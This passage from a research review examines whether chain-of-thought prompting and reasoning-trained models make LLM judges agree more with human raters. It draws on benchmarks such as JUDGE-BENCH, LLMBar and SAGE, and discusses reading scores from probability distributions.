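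The exception is Starling-7B, whose mean correlation rose by 0.14, probably mainly because it gave more usable answers rather than because it judged better. With the standard prompt, open models could write at most 25 tokens, and Starling often failed to give a usable answer. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced unusable answers with random ones. On recipes, only 11% of Starling's answers to the standard prompt were usable, and its correlation was 0.04. With chain-of-thought, it could write up to 1,000 tokens, and the correlation rose to 0.34.

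Timing is another weakness of the comparison. Bavaresco and colleagues ran the standard prompts on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 in June 2024 and the chain-of-thought prompts between October and December. If either company updated its model in the meantime, differences of a few hundredths may be due to the update rather than to chain-of-thought prompting.

Chain-of-thought lowered agreement most on ROSCOE, a set of solutions that GPT-3 wrote to four kinds of reasoning problem. People rated each solution on scales and sorted it into categories. Chain-of-thought barely changed the strongest judges' agreement with the scale ratings, but it lowered kappa on the categories in 34 of 36 combinations of judge and problem type.

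Bad reasoning alone probably didn't cause this. A judge that only became less accurate would drift toward a kappa of 0, but Mixtral-8x7B fell from 0.58 to −0.29 on the math problems, so it disagreed with the raters more often than it would have by chance. GPT-4o's 0.29 is an average over two questions with a standard deviation of 0.77, so its kappa was about 0.83 on one question and −0.25 on the other. The cause may be the required ending. If the question was whether a solution contained some flaw, a judge that had to write "Therefore, No is correct" could easily confuse the label with a verdict on the solution. Bavaresco and colleagues don't investigate this, so for now the ROSCOE categories are weak evidence that reasoning makes models worse at judging math.

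On safety tasks, chain-of-thought made little difference to judges that already agreed poorly with human raters. In DICES, people rated whether a chatbot's replies were safe, and GPT-4o had a negative kappa on all three versions of the dataset, with or without chain-of-thought. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame the "Unsure" option, since the models tended to choose "Unsure" or "Unsafe" rather than calling a reply safe. Chain-of-thought evidently didn't change this tendency. On ToxicChat, where the judges did reasonably well without reasoning, agreement fell with chain-of-thought for all three of the strongest judges in the comparison, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5.

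Chain-of-thought raises agreement most consistently on translation, where correlations with human ratings rose in 26 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset. However, GPT-4o's correlation fell slightly on all four translation datasets, and much of the average gain came from weaker models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which gained between 0.10 and 0.23. Worked examples helped that model just as much. On the 2023 English-to-German data, its correlation was 0.08 with the standard prompt, 0.18 with chain-of-thought and 0.19 with four sample translations and their scores. The small model's gain may therefore come more from using the rating scale better than from reasoning.

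When the task is to spot one particular error, the larger models seem to benefit instead. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could pick which of two translations better fit the surrounding sentences. Only the largest models did better with reasoning. The dataset specified the correct choices, so this is a gain in accuracy rather than in agreement with human raters.

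### Instruction following

LLMBar, which JUDGE-BENCH includes, tests whether a judge can tell an answer that follows the user's instruction from one that merely looks good. Zeng, Yu and colleagues built it from 419 pairs of answers (*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, 2023). In one pair, the user asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The better answer says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum, while the worse one is a long, polished paragraph about Catalonia that never says what happened.

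The pairs include a natural set of 100, which Zeng and colleagues selected and edited from existing preference data. The other 319 form an adversarial set, in which the worse answer is designed to mislead. The labels are more reliable than those in most preference datasets. Two experts agreed on 94% of a sample, compared with 63% for human raters on MT-Bench.

Zeng and colleagues compared a prompt that allowed only a verdict with one that required a brief explanation first. Both prompts contained the same rules, which told the judge to rank how well an answer followed its instruction above qualities such as helpfulness and detail. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. The last column shows how often its verdict on an adversarial pair stayed the same when the order changed.

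| Judge | Accuracy, natural pairs | Accuracy, adversarial pairs | Same verdict in both orders, adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 94.5% | 80.8% → 76.6% | 91.0% → 87.6% |
| PaLM 2 | 83.0% → 73.0% | 65.2% → 55.1% | 72.1% → 39.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 80.5% → 75.5% | 37.1% → 39.0% | 72.0% → 50.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.5% → 74.0% | 30.6% → 33.2% | 61.3% → 53.0% |
| Falcon-180B | 74.0% → 57.0% | 51.4% → 50.4% | 38.2% → 11.5% |

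Explaining before giving a verdict made every judge less accurate on the natural pairs and less consistent on the adversarial ones. Zeng and colleagues noticed that judges often favored the more polished answer even more strongly in their written reasoning than in verdicts given without it.

Chain-of-thought raises LLaMA-2's and GPT-3.5's scores on the adversarial pairs only by making their verdicts less consistent. A judge that picks a different answer when the order is swapped is right once and wrong once, which counts as 50% accuracy for that pair. Both judges started well below 50%, so more of these inconsistent verdicts raised their scores. GPT-3.5 started low partly because Zeng and colleagues had used it to filter the pairs and kept the ones it tended to get wrong. The share of adversarial pairs judged correctly in both orders fell from about 23% to 14% for LLaMA-2 and from about 11%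 to 10% for GPT-3.5.

A year later, JUDGE-BENCH found that chain-of-thought raised agreement on the same adversarial pairs for the stronger models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and especially Llama-3.1-70B, but lowered it for five of the six weaker judges. Llama-3.1-70B's kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.92. If the correct answers are evenly split between the two positions, its accuracy rose from 73% to 96%, about as high as the 95% agreement between human experts. This gain is surprisingly large for such a small change to the prompt and needs replication, especially since GPT-4o reached a kappa of only 0.67 with the same prompt.

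The reversal may have occurred because the newer models are better at reasoning about whether an answer follows an instruction, or because the prompts differed. Zeng and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, whereas the judges in JUDGE-BENCH could use up to 1,000 tokens to reason step by step. Nobody has run the old and new models with both prompts, so the cause is unclear.

*ReIFE* (2024) gives a more general reason to distrust results from a single judge. It tested 25 models with 15 judging protocols on four human-labeled instruction-following datasets and found that a protocol's effectiveness can depend on the model that uses it. Less capable models gained more from improved protocols overall. Chain-of-thought showed the opposite pattern on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, but the protocols in *ReIFE* cover much more than chain-of-thought, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

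### Marking mathematics and physics

The idea that reasoning should help a model grade math answers goes back to MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a problem it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the answers in the prompt misled it. They tested three prompts on ten math questions, with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B shown in both orders, for 20 judgments per prompt. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 judgments with the default prompt, 6 with chain-of-thought and 3 with a reference answer.

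Their chain-of-thought prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers, whereas the default prompt only asked for a short explanation of the comparison. The improvement is therefore evidence that this particular kind of reasoning helps. The test had only ten questions, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain, and this too is an improvement in accuracy.

A much larger test with human marks supports the same conclusion. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers, and three people had marked them, usually out of one or two marks. The judge either gave a mark directly or reasoned step by step first. The table shows its average error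 as a share of the marks available.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Direct mark | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.185 | 0.108 |
| A correct solution | 0.112 | 0.066 |
| A false solution | 0.369 | 0.253 |

On a question worth one mark, an error of 0.185 means that 18.5% of answers get the wrong mark. Chain-of-thought reduced the error by about 40% when the judge had no solution or a correct one, and by about 30% when it had a wrong one. With a correct solution and chain-of-thought, DeepSeek's error came close to the error of 0.051 that Yeadon and colleagues report between human markers. They suggest that working through the steps helps the model catch numerical errors.

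Chain-of-thought only partly offset the effect of a false solution. The judge made more errors with a false solution and chain-of-thought (0.253) than with neither a solution nor chain-of-thought (0.185). The experiment used only one judge model and no student answers, so the gain may differ in a real classroom.

Unconstrained chain-of-thought seems to help judges less on competition problems that require a full proof. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) tested five judge models on two human-graded benchmarks, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems, each with a reference solution and an expert's grade from 0 to 7 (*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, 2026). On these benchmarks, unconstrained chain-of-thought often made the judges' scores less consistent and did not significantly change their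 performance.

Structured chain-of-thought, in which the prompt constrains how the judge reasons, often produced scores closer to human grades than scoring without reasoning did, especially for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. The most dependable prompt had the judge explicitly compare the student's solution with a reference answer. Its correlation with human grades was among the three highest on all five models and the highest on three. More elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and a debate between judges, consistently did worse than simpler ones.

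The comparison prompt's success doesn't show how much the reasoning and the reference answer each contributed, but it fits an earlier result on partial credit. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o grade students' written explanations of how they had solved three physics problems. Detailed instructions for reasoning and detailed instructions for comparison both led to more accurate grades than a simple chain-of-thought prompt. The difference between the two detailed prompts was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. What the judge was told to reason about therefore mattered. But all these prompts asked for some kind of analysis, so the result doesn't show whether a simple chain-of-thought prompt is better than one with no chain-of-thought.

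Even within competition math, the best way of reasoning varies by problem. *Mixture of Graders* compared 13 grading strategies on IMO-GradingBench and Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, which has 500 problems and 1,000 annotated solutions. The comparison prompt was again the best default, but for 76% of problems another strategy did better in hindsight.

That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by luck, any given default would still fail to come first on 12 problems out of 13, or 92%. A small model that learned to choose a strategy using only the problem and the reference answer provides better evidence. On Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, it reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy, so at least some of the differences between problems are predictable.

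### Does it matter whether the verdict can be checked?

A natural explanation is that reasoning helps when a judge can reach the verdict through checkable steps, such as redoing a calculation, but not when the verdict rests on an overall impression. The results for physics marking and the MT-Bench questions fit this explanation well, as do GPT-4o's small drops in agreement on recipes, phone conversations and Topical-Chat, where raters mostly gave their impressions.

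JUDGE-BENCH allows a rough comparison between factual and more subjective tasks, because the same judges used the same style of prompt on both. Five of its sets of labels depend mainly on checkable facts: the two LLMBar sets, the logical arguments, the factual consistency of summaries and the ratings of math solutions. Chain-of-thought raised agreement on these by an average of 0.04 for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemini 1.5. It lowered agreement by an average of 0.03 on six sets that depend more on impressions (the ratings for Topical-Chat, Persona Chat, Switchboard, DailyDialog, NewsRoom and recipes).

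The difference is in the predicted direction, but most of it comes from Llama-3.1-70B's large gain on adversarial pairs. Without the adversarial set, the average gain on checkable tasks is zero. The sorting of tasks is also debatable, and it leaves out the ROSCOE categories, which would have made the checkable tasks look worse. Averaging changes in kappa with changes in ρ is crude.

Some results are hard to reconcile with the explanation. Few questions are more checkable than whether an argument in propositional logic is valid, yet Llama-3.1-70B's kappa stayed at 0.40 and GPT-4o's rose only from 0.42 to 0.47. A judge can check a one-sentence summary against its article fact by fact, but on QAGS agreement changed by 0.04 or less for eight of the nine judges. Free reasoning had no significant effect on the grading of proofs. Conversely, explaining first greatly raised GPT-3.5's agreement with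 experts on coherence in Chiang and Lee's experiment, although coherence is largely a matter of impression.

Yeadon and colleagues found that the judges' ranking of physics essays had almost no correlation with the human ranking, while the same models ranked answers to structured questions fairly well. They compared direct marking with chain-of-thought only on the structured questions, so the essay results are not further evidence about whether reasoning helps. The essay results do show that some things are hard to judge, and that the human marks themselves may be unreliable.

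The results make more sense if chain-of-thought raises agreement only when a task is checkable and the judge makes mistakes that writing out the steps would fix. On the ROSCOE math solutions, the strongest judges already had correlations of more than 0.8 with the human ratings without writing any reasoning, so there was little left to gain. Competition proofs may have the opposite problem, since a judge that can't reliably follow a proof will write an analysis no more trustworthy than its first guess. Short physics questions may fall in between, since DeepSeek-V3.2 made many errors when it marked them directly and could correct a large share by working through them.

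The reasoning also has to address the right question. GPT-4 graded MT-Bench answers better when it solved each problem first, and structured reasoning beat free reasoning on competition proofs. On LLMBar, older models often praised the wrong answer in their explanations. But structure can't be essential on every task, because DeepSeek-V3.2 improved on the physics questions when simply told to reason step by step. Short questions with a definite answer may provide enough structure themselves.

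## How can reasoning before the score lower agreement?

Reasoning can make a judge agree less with people even when everything it writes is sensible. Before writing a score, a judge assigns a probability to each possible score, and these probabilities can show a slight preference that the final score doesn't. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, argue that a single piece of written reasoning commits the judge to one view of the text. The probabilities then concentrate on one or two scores, and the slight preference disappears.

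### Reading a verdict from the probabilities

The judgment distribution is the set of probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible scores. Its mode is the most likely score, which the judge outputs under greedy decoding (always choosing the most likely next token). Its mean is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, which G-Eval uses as its score.

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two texts:

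| | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Text B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.8 |

The modes tie, while the means rank A first, mainly because the judge is four times as likely to give A an 8.

If the judge reasons before it scores, its reasoning might focus on A's clear opening and lead to an 8, or on a clumsy sentence further down and lead to a 6. If each reasoning trace ends in one score, drawn at random with the probabilities in the table, A wins 51% of the time, the texts tie 37% of the time and B wins 12% of the time. If people prefer A and a tie counts as half right, the judge's expected accuracy is 69.5%, whereas comparing the original means would always pick A. Taking the mean after the reasoning doesn't help, because by then the judge has put all its probability on one score.

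More generally, the variance of a judge's score $S$ has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S)=E[\operatorname{Var}(S\mid T)]+\operatorname{Var}(E[S\mid T]),$$

where $T$ is the trace. The first part is the doubt that remains once the judge has written a particular trace. The second is how much its expected score would vary from one trace to another. The probabilities after a single trace reflect only the first part. In the example that part is zero, so the judge looks certain even though a second attempt could easily end in a different score.

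A narrower distribution is sometimes justified. If the reasoning reveals a wrong date in a summary, the judge should become more certain that the summary is inconsistent with its article. Narrowing does harm when the direction of the reasoning is partly arbitrary.

There is also a general reason to prefer the mean. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) explains that the mean is the best guess when the penalty for an error grows with the square of its size, while the mode is best when only an exact match counts.

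The judge's probabilities do seem to carry useful information, as this argument assumes. When Llama-3.1-8B scored RewardBench responses without reasoning, its modes tied on 35% of pairs, and on those pairs the means were right 69% of the time. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of Wang, Zhang and Choi's 120 comparisons, which covered judging with and without reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with single scores for AI agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, where 27% of comparisons tied. However, those scores were meant to predict which attempts had succeeded, rather than to match human ratings.

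### What happened when judges stopped reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o and three small open models, including Prometheus-2-7B, which was trained specifically for judging. They tested each prompt with and without a request for a short explanation before the score. The judges scored responses from 1 to 9, and the response with the higher score won. A judge earned one point for picking the correct winner and half a point for a tie.

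The table shows accuracy with and without reasoning when the judge saw one response at a time.

| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% → 84.0% | 87.4% → 88.0% | 81.9% → 80.5% | 83.6% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% → 72.2% | 72.7% → 79.3% | 74.9% → 71.9% | 78.7% → 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% → 62.7% | 63.8% → 72.1% | 59.5% → 66.2% | 62.6% → 74.0% |
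| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% → 66.0% | 64.6% → 75.2% | 72.5% → 73.5% | 72.1% → 81.6% |

Wang, Zhang and Choi also had the judges score both responses in one prompt. Across both ways of scoring, with RewardBench's four categories and MT-Bench counted separately, 40 comparisons used the mean. Judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of them, more accurate with reasoning in nine, and equally accurate in one.

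The score distributions were narrower with reasoning. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single responses fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1. On the original 9-point scale, those values are about 0.8 and 0.3 points.

The best evidence that the narrower distributions and lower accuracy are related is that removing reasoning helped the mean more than the mode. When judges scored single responses on RewardBench, it raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean and only 1.4 with the mode. If reasoning simply made judges worse, both should suffer about equally. Most of the gain therefore depended on using the probabilities. The small effect on the mode also resembles the small average effect in JUDGE-BENCH, which used only written answers.

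Whether reasoning helped Llama on MT-Bench depended on the readout. Removing reasoning lowered its accuracy by 3.0 points with the mode but raised it by 2.8 with the mean. Without reasoning, the modes tied on 45% of pairs instead of 25%, so the mode lost many half points. The means still ranked most of the tied responses correctly. An experimenter who recorded only the written scores would have concluded that reasoning helps this judge agree with people.

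This explanation fits GPT-4o less well. Its score distribution narrowed more than Llama's, whose standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.101 to 0.060, but GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed. Its reasoning may have been good enough to make up for the lost information, or much of its added certainty may have been justified. On MT-Bench pairs with several human votes, the spread of GPT-4o's scores correlated only weakly with the spread of the votes, at 0.24 without reasoning and 0.21 with it.

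The small judges also lost a lot of accuracy from reasoning on math and code, which is surprising if reasoning helps when a judge can check the answer. On that part of RewardBench, removing reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9% and Prometheus's from 61.3% to 77.6%, using the mean. One possible explanation is that the judges were told to write a short explanation but never told to solve the problem. Small models may also make too many mistakes for their working to be useful. And since the math pairs set a reference answer against a model's wrong answer, a judge may be able to tell the two apart partly by style, without checking the math.

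RewardBench mostly tests accuracy, so the results on MT-Bench are better evidence about agreement with people. Judges did better on MT-Bench without reasoning in six of the eight scoring comparisons that used the mean. Omitting reasoning helped Mistral and Prometheus a lot when they scored one response at a time, but changed GPT-4o's results by no more than half a point in either direction. These figures cover only the 1,132 pairs on which the human votes were unanimous. Some of those pairs count as unanimous only because they have a single vote, which is true of 853 of the dataset's 1,814 pairs.

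### Choosing directly between two texts

Small judges were usually more accurate with reasoning when they compared two responses without scoring either. With the mean, removing reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy on MT-Bench from 80.0% to 76.5%, Mistral's from 73.5% to 65.5% and Prometheus's from 75.4% to 33.4%. All three also did worse on RewardBench without reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5% on RewardBench but fell from 87.3% to 85.9% on MT-Bench.

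Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses at once is harder for a judge, so reasoning through the comparison helps a small model more than the narrower distribution hurts it. The same models performed well without reasoning when they scored both responses in one prompt, with Prometheus reaching 80.9% on MT-Bench. Scoring each response may itself act as a small reasoning step.

Prometheus's 33.4% probably has another cause, since random guessing would be right about half the time. A preference for the first response can't explain it either, because each pair appeared in both orders and the preference would cancel out. The judge had to answer with ">" or "<" and may have mixed up the two symbols. If so, the figure exaggerates how much the judge needed to reason about the responses.

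When GPT-4o chose directly between MT-Bench responses, reasoning made it more accurate but also raised the mean squared error between its stated preference and the share of human votes from 0.101 to 0.136. With reasoning, it was overconfident on pairs that divided people, which would matter to someone who sends uncertain cases to a human rater.

Probabilities also help when a judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. Suppose it gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 40% chance when A comes second. The two written verdicts conflict, which counts as a tie, but averaging the probabilities gives A 65%. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama reason before choosing in a version of the test that allowed ties. When they combined its two written verdicts, it was right on 57.5% of MT-Bench pairs. When they combined the probabilities first and then took the most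 likely verdict, it was right on 78.1%. This judge's probabilities therefore still contained some useful information after it reasoned.

### Would many traces restore what one trace loses?

If the score from a single trace leaves out part of the judge's uncertainty, averaging the scores from many traces should recover it. Some traces for text A will end at 6, more at 7 and many at 8, and their average will approach 7.3. In the earlier example, A would score higher than B 51% of the time with one trace per text, about 85% with 5 and about 99% with 20.

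The number of reasoning traces may explain why reasoning lowered agreement for Wang, Zhang and Choi while explanations raised it for Chiang and Lee. Chiang and Lee's explanation-first judge averaged 20 ratings per text, each with its own analysis. Wang, Zhang and Choi used one greedy trace, so the result depended on the direction that trace happened to take. Reasoning could help when ratings are averaged over many traces but often hurt when they rely on a single trace. This is an inference, since neither study varied the number of traces while comparing judges with and without reasoning. Wang, Zhang and Choi list averaging over many reasoned judgments among the things they did not test.

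Even if the inference is correct, it does not explain why reasoning improved Chiang and Lee's judge. They also averaged 20 ratings for the judge that wrote only a score, which kept its distribution intact too, but that judge still agreed less with people on summaries. Averaging can remove a disadvantage of reasoning, but the advantage must have another cause, such as closer attention to the criterion or a less restrictive output format.

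Chiang, Lee and Lukasik partly tested whether single traces lose information, using versions of Mistral-7B that they trained to reason and then score. A conventionally trained version correlated better with the target scores when they averaged its scores over more traces. TRACT, which they trained so that its mean score after a single trace would be accurate, did about equally well with one trace or several. A loss of information in single traces would explain the conventional version's improvement, but that version also drew each final score at random from its score distribution. Some of the improvement therefore came from averaging out those random draws, and would have appeared even if every trace had been the same.

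Their other experiments suggest that the loss isn't inevitable. They trained one judge conventionally on its own reasoning, then took both its written score and the mean of its probability distribution over scores after a single trace. Pearson's r averaged 0.521 with the written scores and 0.617 with the means, so the probabilities after the trace still contained a good deal of information. When they trained judges specifically to produce accurate means, the one that reasoned did slightly better than the one that didn't, with an average r of 0.650 against 0.623. However, all the training scores and at least some of the test scores came from GPT-4, so these correlations don't measure agreement with people.

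*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) also fits the inference, though it shows the value of averaging more clearly than any harm from reasoning. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.635 for one greedy score given after reasoning and 0.664 for the average of five scores given without reasoning. But one greedy score without reasoning did no better, at 0.636, and averaging five scores given after reasoning raised the correlation to 0.666. The experiment did not test the method that Wang, Zhang and Choi used, which takes the probability-weighted mean score after one trace.

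### Does reasoning make verdicts more consistent?

In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that judges usually contradicted themselves more often without reasoning, which seems to suggest the opposite effect. Their test suite, SAGE, uses no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and a judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they tend to be close in quality.

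SAGE measures two kinds of inconsistency. The first is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. The second is the smallest number of verdicts that must change to produce a coherent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts.

Feng and colleagues normally asked the judge for an explanation before the verdict. They repeated the test with a prompt asking for only the verdict. The table shows how often the order of the answers changed the verdict, with and without reasoning, for seven of the 13 judges.

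| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% → 8.2% | 25.0% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% → 15.2% | 43.6% → 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% → 12.9% | 46.7% → 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% → 15.2% | 50.2% → 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% → 12.9% | 38.8% → 38.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% → 18.0% | 41.3% → 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 36.4% | 57.3% → 62.5% |

Without reasoning, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on the easy set and seven did on the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need reasoning on hard comparisons, while some of the best do as well or better without it. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-30B fit the claim about the best models. But GPT-4o-mini, one of the least consistent judges on the hard set, also improved without reasoning, and the small Qwen3-4B hardly changed. The results for models trained to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are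 hard to interpret because these models may have reasoned before answering even when the prompt asked only for a verdict.

SAGE conflicts with Wang, Zhang and Choi's results less than it first appears to. Its judges chose directly between two answers, a task where small models also needed reasoning in the earlier study. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, and it did worse without reasoning in both. SAGE also counts written verdicts and ignores probabilities. If reversing the order of the answers moves a judge's probability that answer A is better from 55% to 45%, SAGE treats this the same as a move from 98% to 2%. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the size of these shifts and found that reasoning made extreme ones more common. A judge without reasoning could therefore change its verdict more often even if the order affects its probabilities less.

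A judge can be consistent without agreeing with human raters. A judge that always picks the longer answer, or calls every pair a tie, never contradicts itself, so it would get a perfect score on SAGE even though people would often disagree with it.

Feng and colleagues argue that consistency is nevertheless a good proxy for accuracy. If a correct set of verdicts must form a coherent ranking, a judge has made at least as many errors as the minimum number of verdicts that would have to change to remove its contradictions. This lower bound is valid, but it doesn't limit how many other errors the judge can make. Feng and colleagues also found that less consistent models made more errors on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and on RewardBench 2, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 across the 13 models. But more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so these correlations don't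 show that a prompt that makes one model more consistent will also make it more accurate.

In Wang, Zhang and Choi's experiments, the judging method that was less sensitive to the order of the responses sometimes agreed less with people. GPT-4o ranked all six responses to each MT-Bench question, either directly or after writing out a verdict on every pair. The direct rankings depended more on the order of the responses, but they agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs, compared with 83.7% for the rankings made after written verdicts.

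## Do models trained to reason agree more with human raters?

In most of the experiments so far, the judge's reasoning was a short explanation requested in the prompt. Developers now also train models to reason at length before they answer, largely on problems with checkable solutions, such as math and code. As judges, these models are clearly better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The evidence that they agree more with human raters is much weaker. On translations, summaries and images, most comparisons showed either little gain in agreement or a loss.

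### What the switch changes

When a prompt asks a judge to explain its score, the explanation is part of the answer and is usually short. In thinking mode, the model first writes a separate trace, which can be thousands of tokens long, where it can try an approach, check it and switch to another. Training has made these traces useful for solving problems, but it rarely rewards a model for scoring a summary as people would.

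Many recent models let the user turn thinking on or off. Researchers can give the same model the same items in both modes, so a difference in agreement can't come from the model's size or training data. Comparing two different models isolates the effect of thinking less well. DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a version of DeepSeek-V3 with extra training in reasoning, so comparing the two measures everything the extra training changed, including any skill it damaged.

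*Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models can keep reasoning when told not to, so switching thinking off may not fully stop it. With thinking on, the amount of reasoning varies widely between models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), the average trace ranged from 33 tokens for a Claude model to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

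### Human ratings of translations, summaries and images

*DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of summaries and three sets of translations, all scored by human raters. The summary judges used G-Eval's prompts. The translation judges listed the errors in each translation and graded their severity, much as the human raters had done. Each cell in the table gives the non-reasoning model's correlation with the raters, then the reasoning model's, using Kendall's τ for summaries and Pearson's r for translations.

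| Ordinary and reasoning model | SummEval | Eval4NLP summaries | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.399 → 0.351 | 0.630 → 0.583 | 0.490 → 0.364 | 0.394 → 0.398 | 0.512 → 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, R1-Llama-70B | 0.375 → 0.315 | 0.624 → 0.556 | 0.590 → 0.421 | 0.420 → 0.365 | 0.522 → 0.451 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-Qwen-32B | 0.393 → 0.355 | 0.619 → 0.564 | 0.521 → 0.388 | 0.390 → 0.338 | 0.519 → 0.465 |
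| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-Llama-8B | 0.228 → 0.174 | 0.488 → 0.368 | 0.476 → 0.310 | 0.335 → 0.325 | 0.421 → 0.410 |
| GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini (high effort) | 0.346 → 0.337 | 0.634 → 0.644 | 0.410 → 0.577 | 0.435 → 0.421 | 0.487 → 0.568 |

In the first four rows, the reasoning model agreed less with the raters in 19 of 20 comparisons. By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini agreed with them much more than GPT-4o-mini did on two of the three language pairs, but Larionov and colleagues only presume that GPT-4o-mini is o3-mini's counterpart.

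If reasoning helps judges check facts, it should help most with rating the consistency of summaries. On that criterion, DeepSeek-R1's correlation with human ratings was much higher than DeepSeek-V3's (0.565 against 0.331), and R1-Qwen-32B also did better than its non-reasoning counterpart. The other three reasoning models did worse than their counterparts, and o3-mini's correlation was well below GPT-4o-mini's (0.242 against 0.430). SummEval is a poor test of this criterion, though, because most of its systems have nearly perfect consistency scores.

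These losses may come from how the models were trained rather than from thinking itself. The three smaller R1 models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, and this training may have made them worse at judging language whether or not they think first.

o3-mini allows a cleaner comparison because users can set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Going from low to high raised its correlation from 0.471 to 0.577 on English–German and from 0.491 to 0.568 on Chinese–English, but only from 0.413 to 0.421 on Hebrew–English. On both sets of summaries, the correlations at the three settings were within 0.004 of each other. More reasoning may help the model find more translation errors, which would matter when the human score is itself a count of errors. Even low effort involves some reasoning, so the test can't show how reasoning compares with no reasoning.

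*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent gain on newer translations either. It used 2024 data from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Experts mark each translation error as minor, major or critical; a minor error usually subtracts 1 point from the score and a major one 5. Reasoning models did worse than their ordinary counterparts in nearly half of the settings. They also used about as many tokens on easy translations as on hard ones, and found errors in translations that the experts considered flawless.

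The item-level accuracies for English–Spanish can't show much about any judge. DeepSeek-R1, three other reasoning models and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored 68.0%, as did BLEU, a metric from 2002 that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation. The measure is calibrated for ties, so a judge would probably get 68.0% by calling every pair a tie.

The most direct test comes from *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), which had three models rate the creativity of AI-generated images and hand-drawn sketches with thinking on and off, and compared the scores with human ratings. Across the six comparisons, the effect of thinking on the correlation ranged from an increase of 0.012 (Kimi K2.5 on sketches) to a decrease of 0.075 (Qwen 3.6 Plus on AI-generated images). For these models, thinking used more tokens with little or no improvement in agreement. But creativity is one of the least checkable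 criteria, so the result may not extend to translation errors.

There seems to be no comparable on-off test against human ratings of dialogue.

### One criterion at a time

Smaller judges may benefit more, at least when they have to apply a specific criterion. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal judges, which see an image as well as text. For each question about an image, a judge compared two responses on one criterion at a time, such as factuality or expressiveness. The benchmark has 1,000 of these judgments on open-ended tasks, such as captioning, and 425 on "verifiable reasoning" tasks, such as math problems and visual puzzles.

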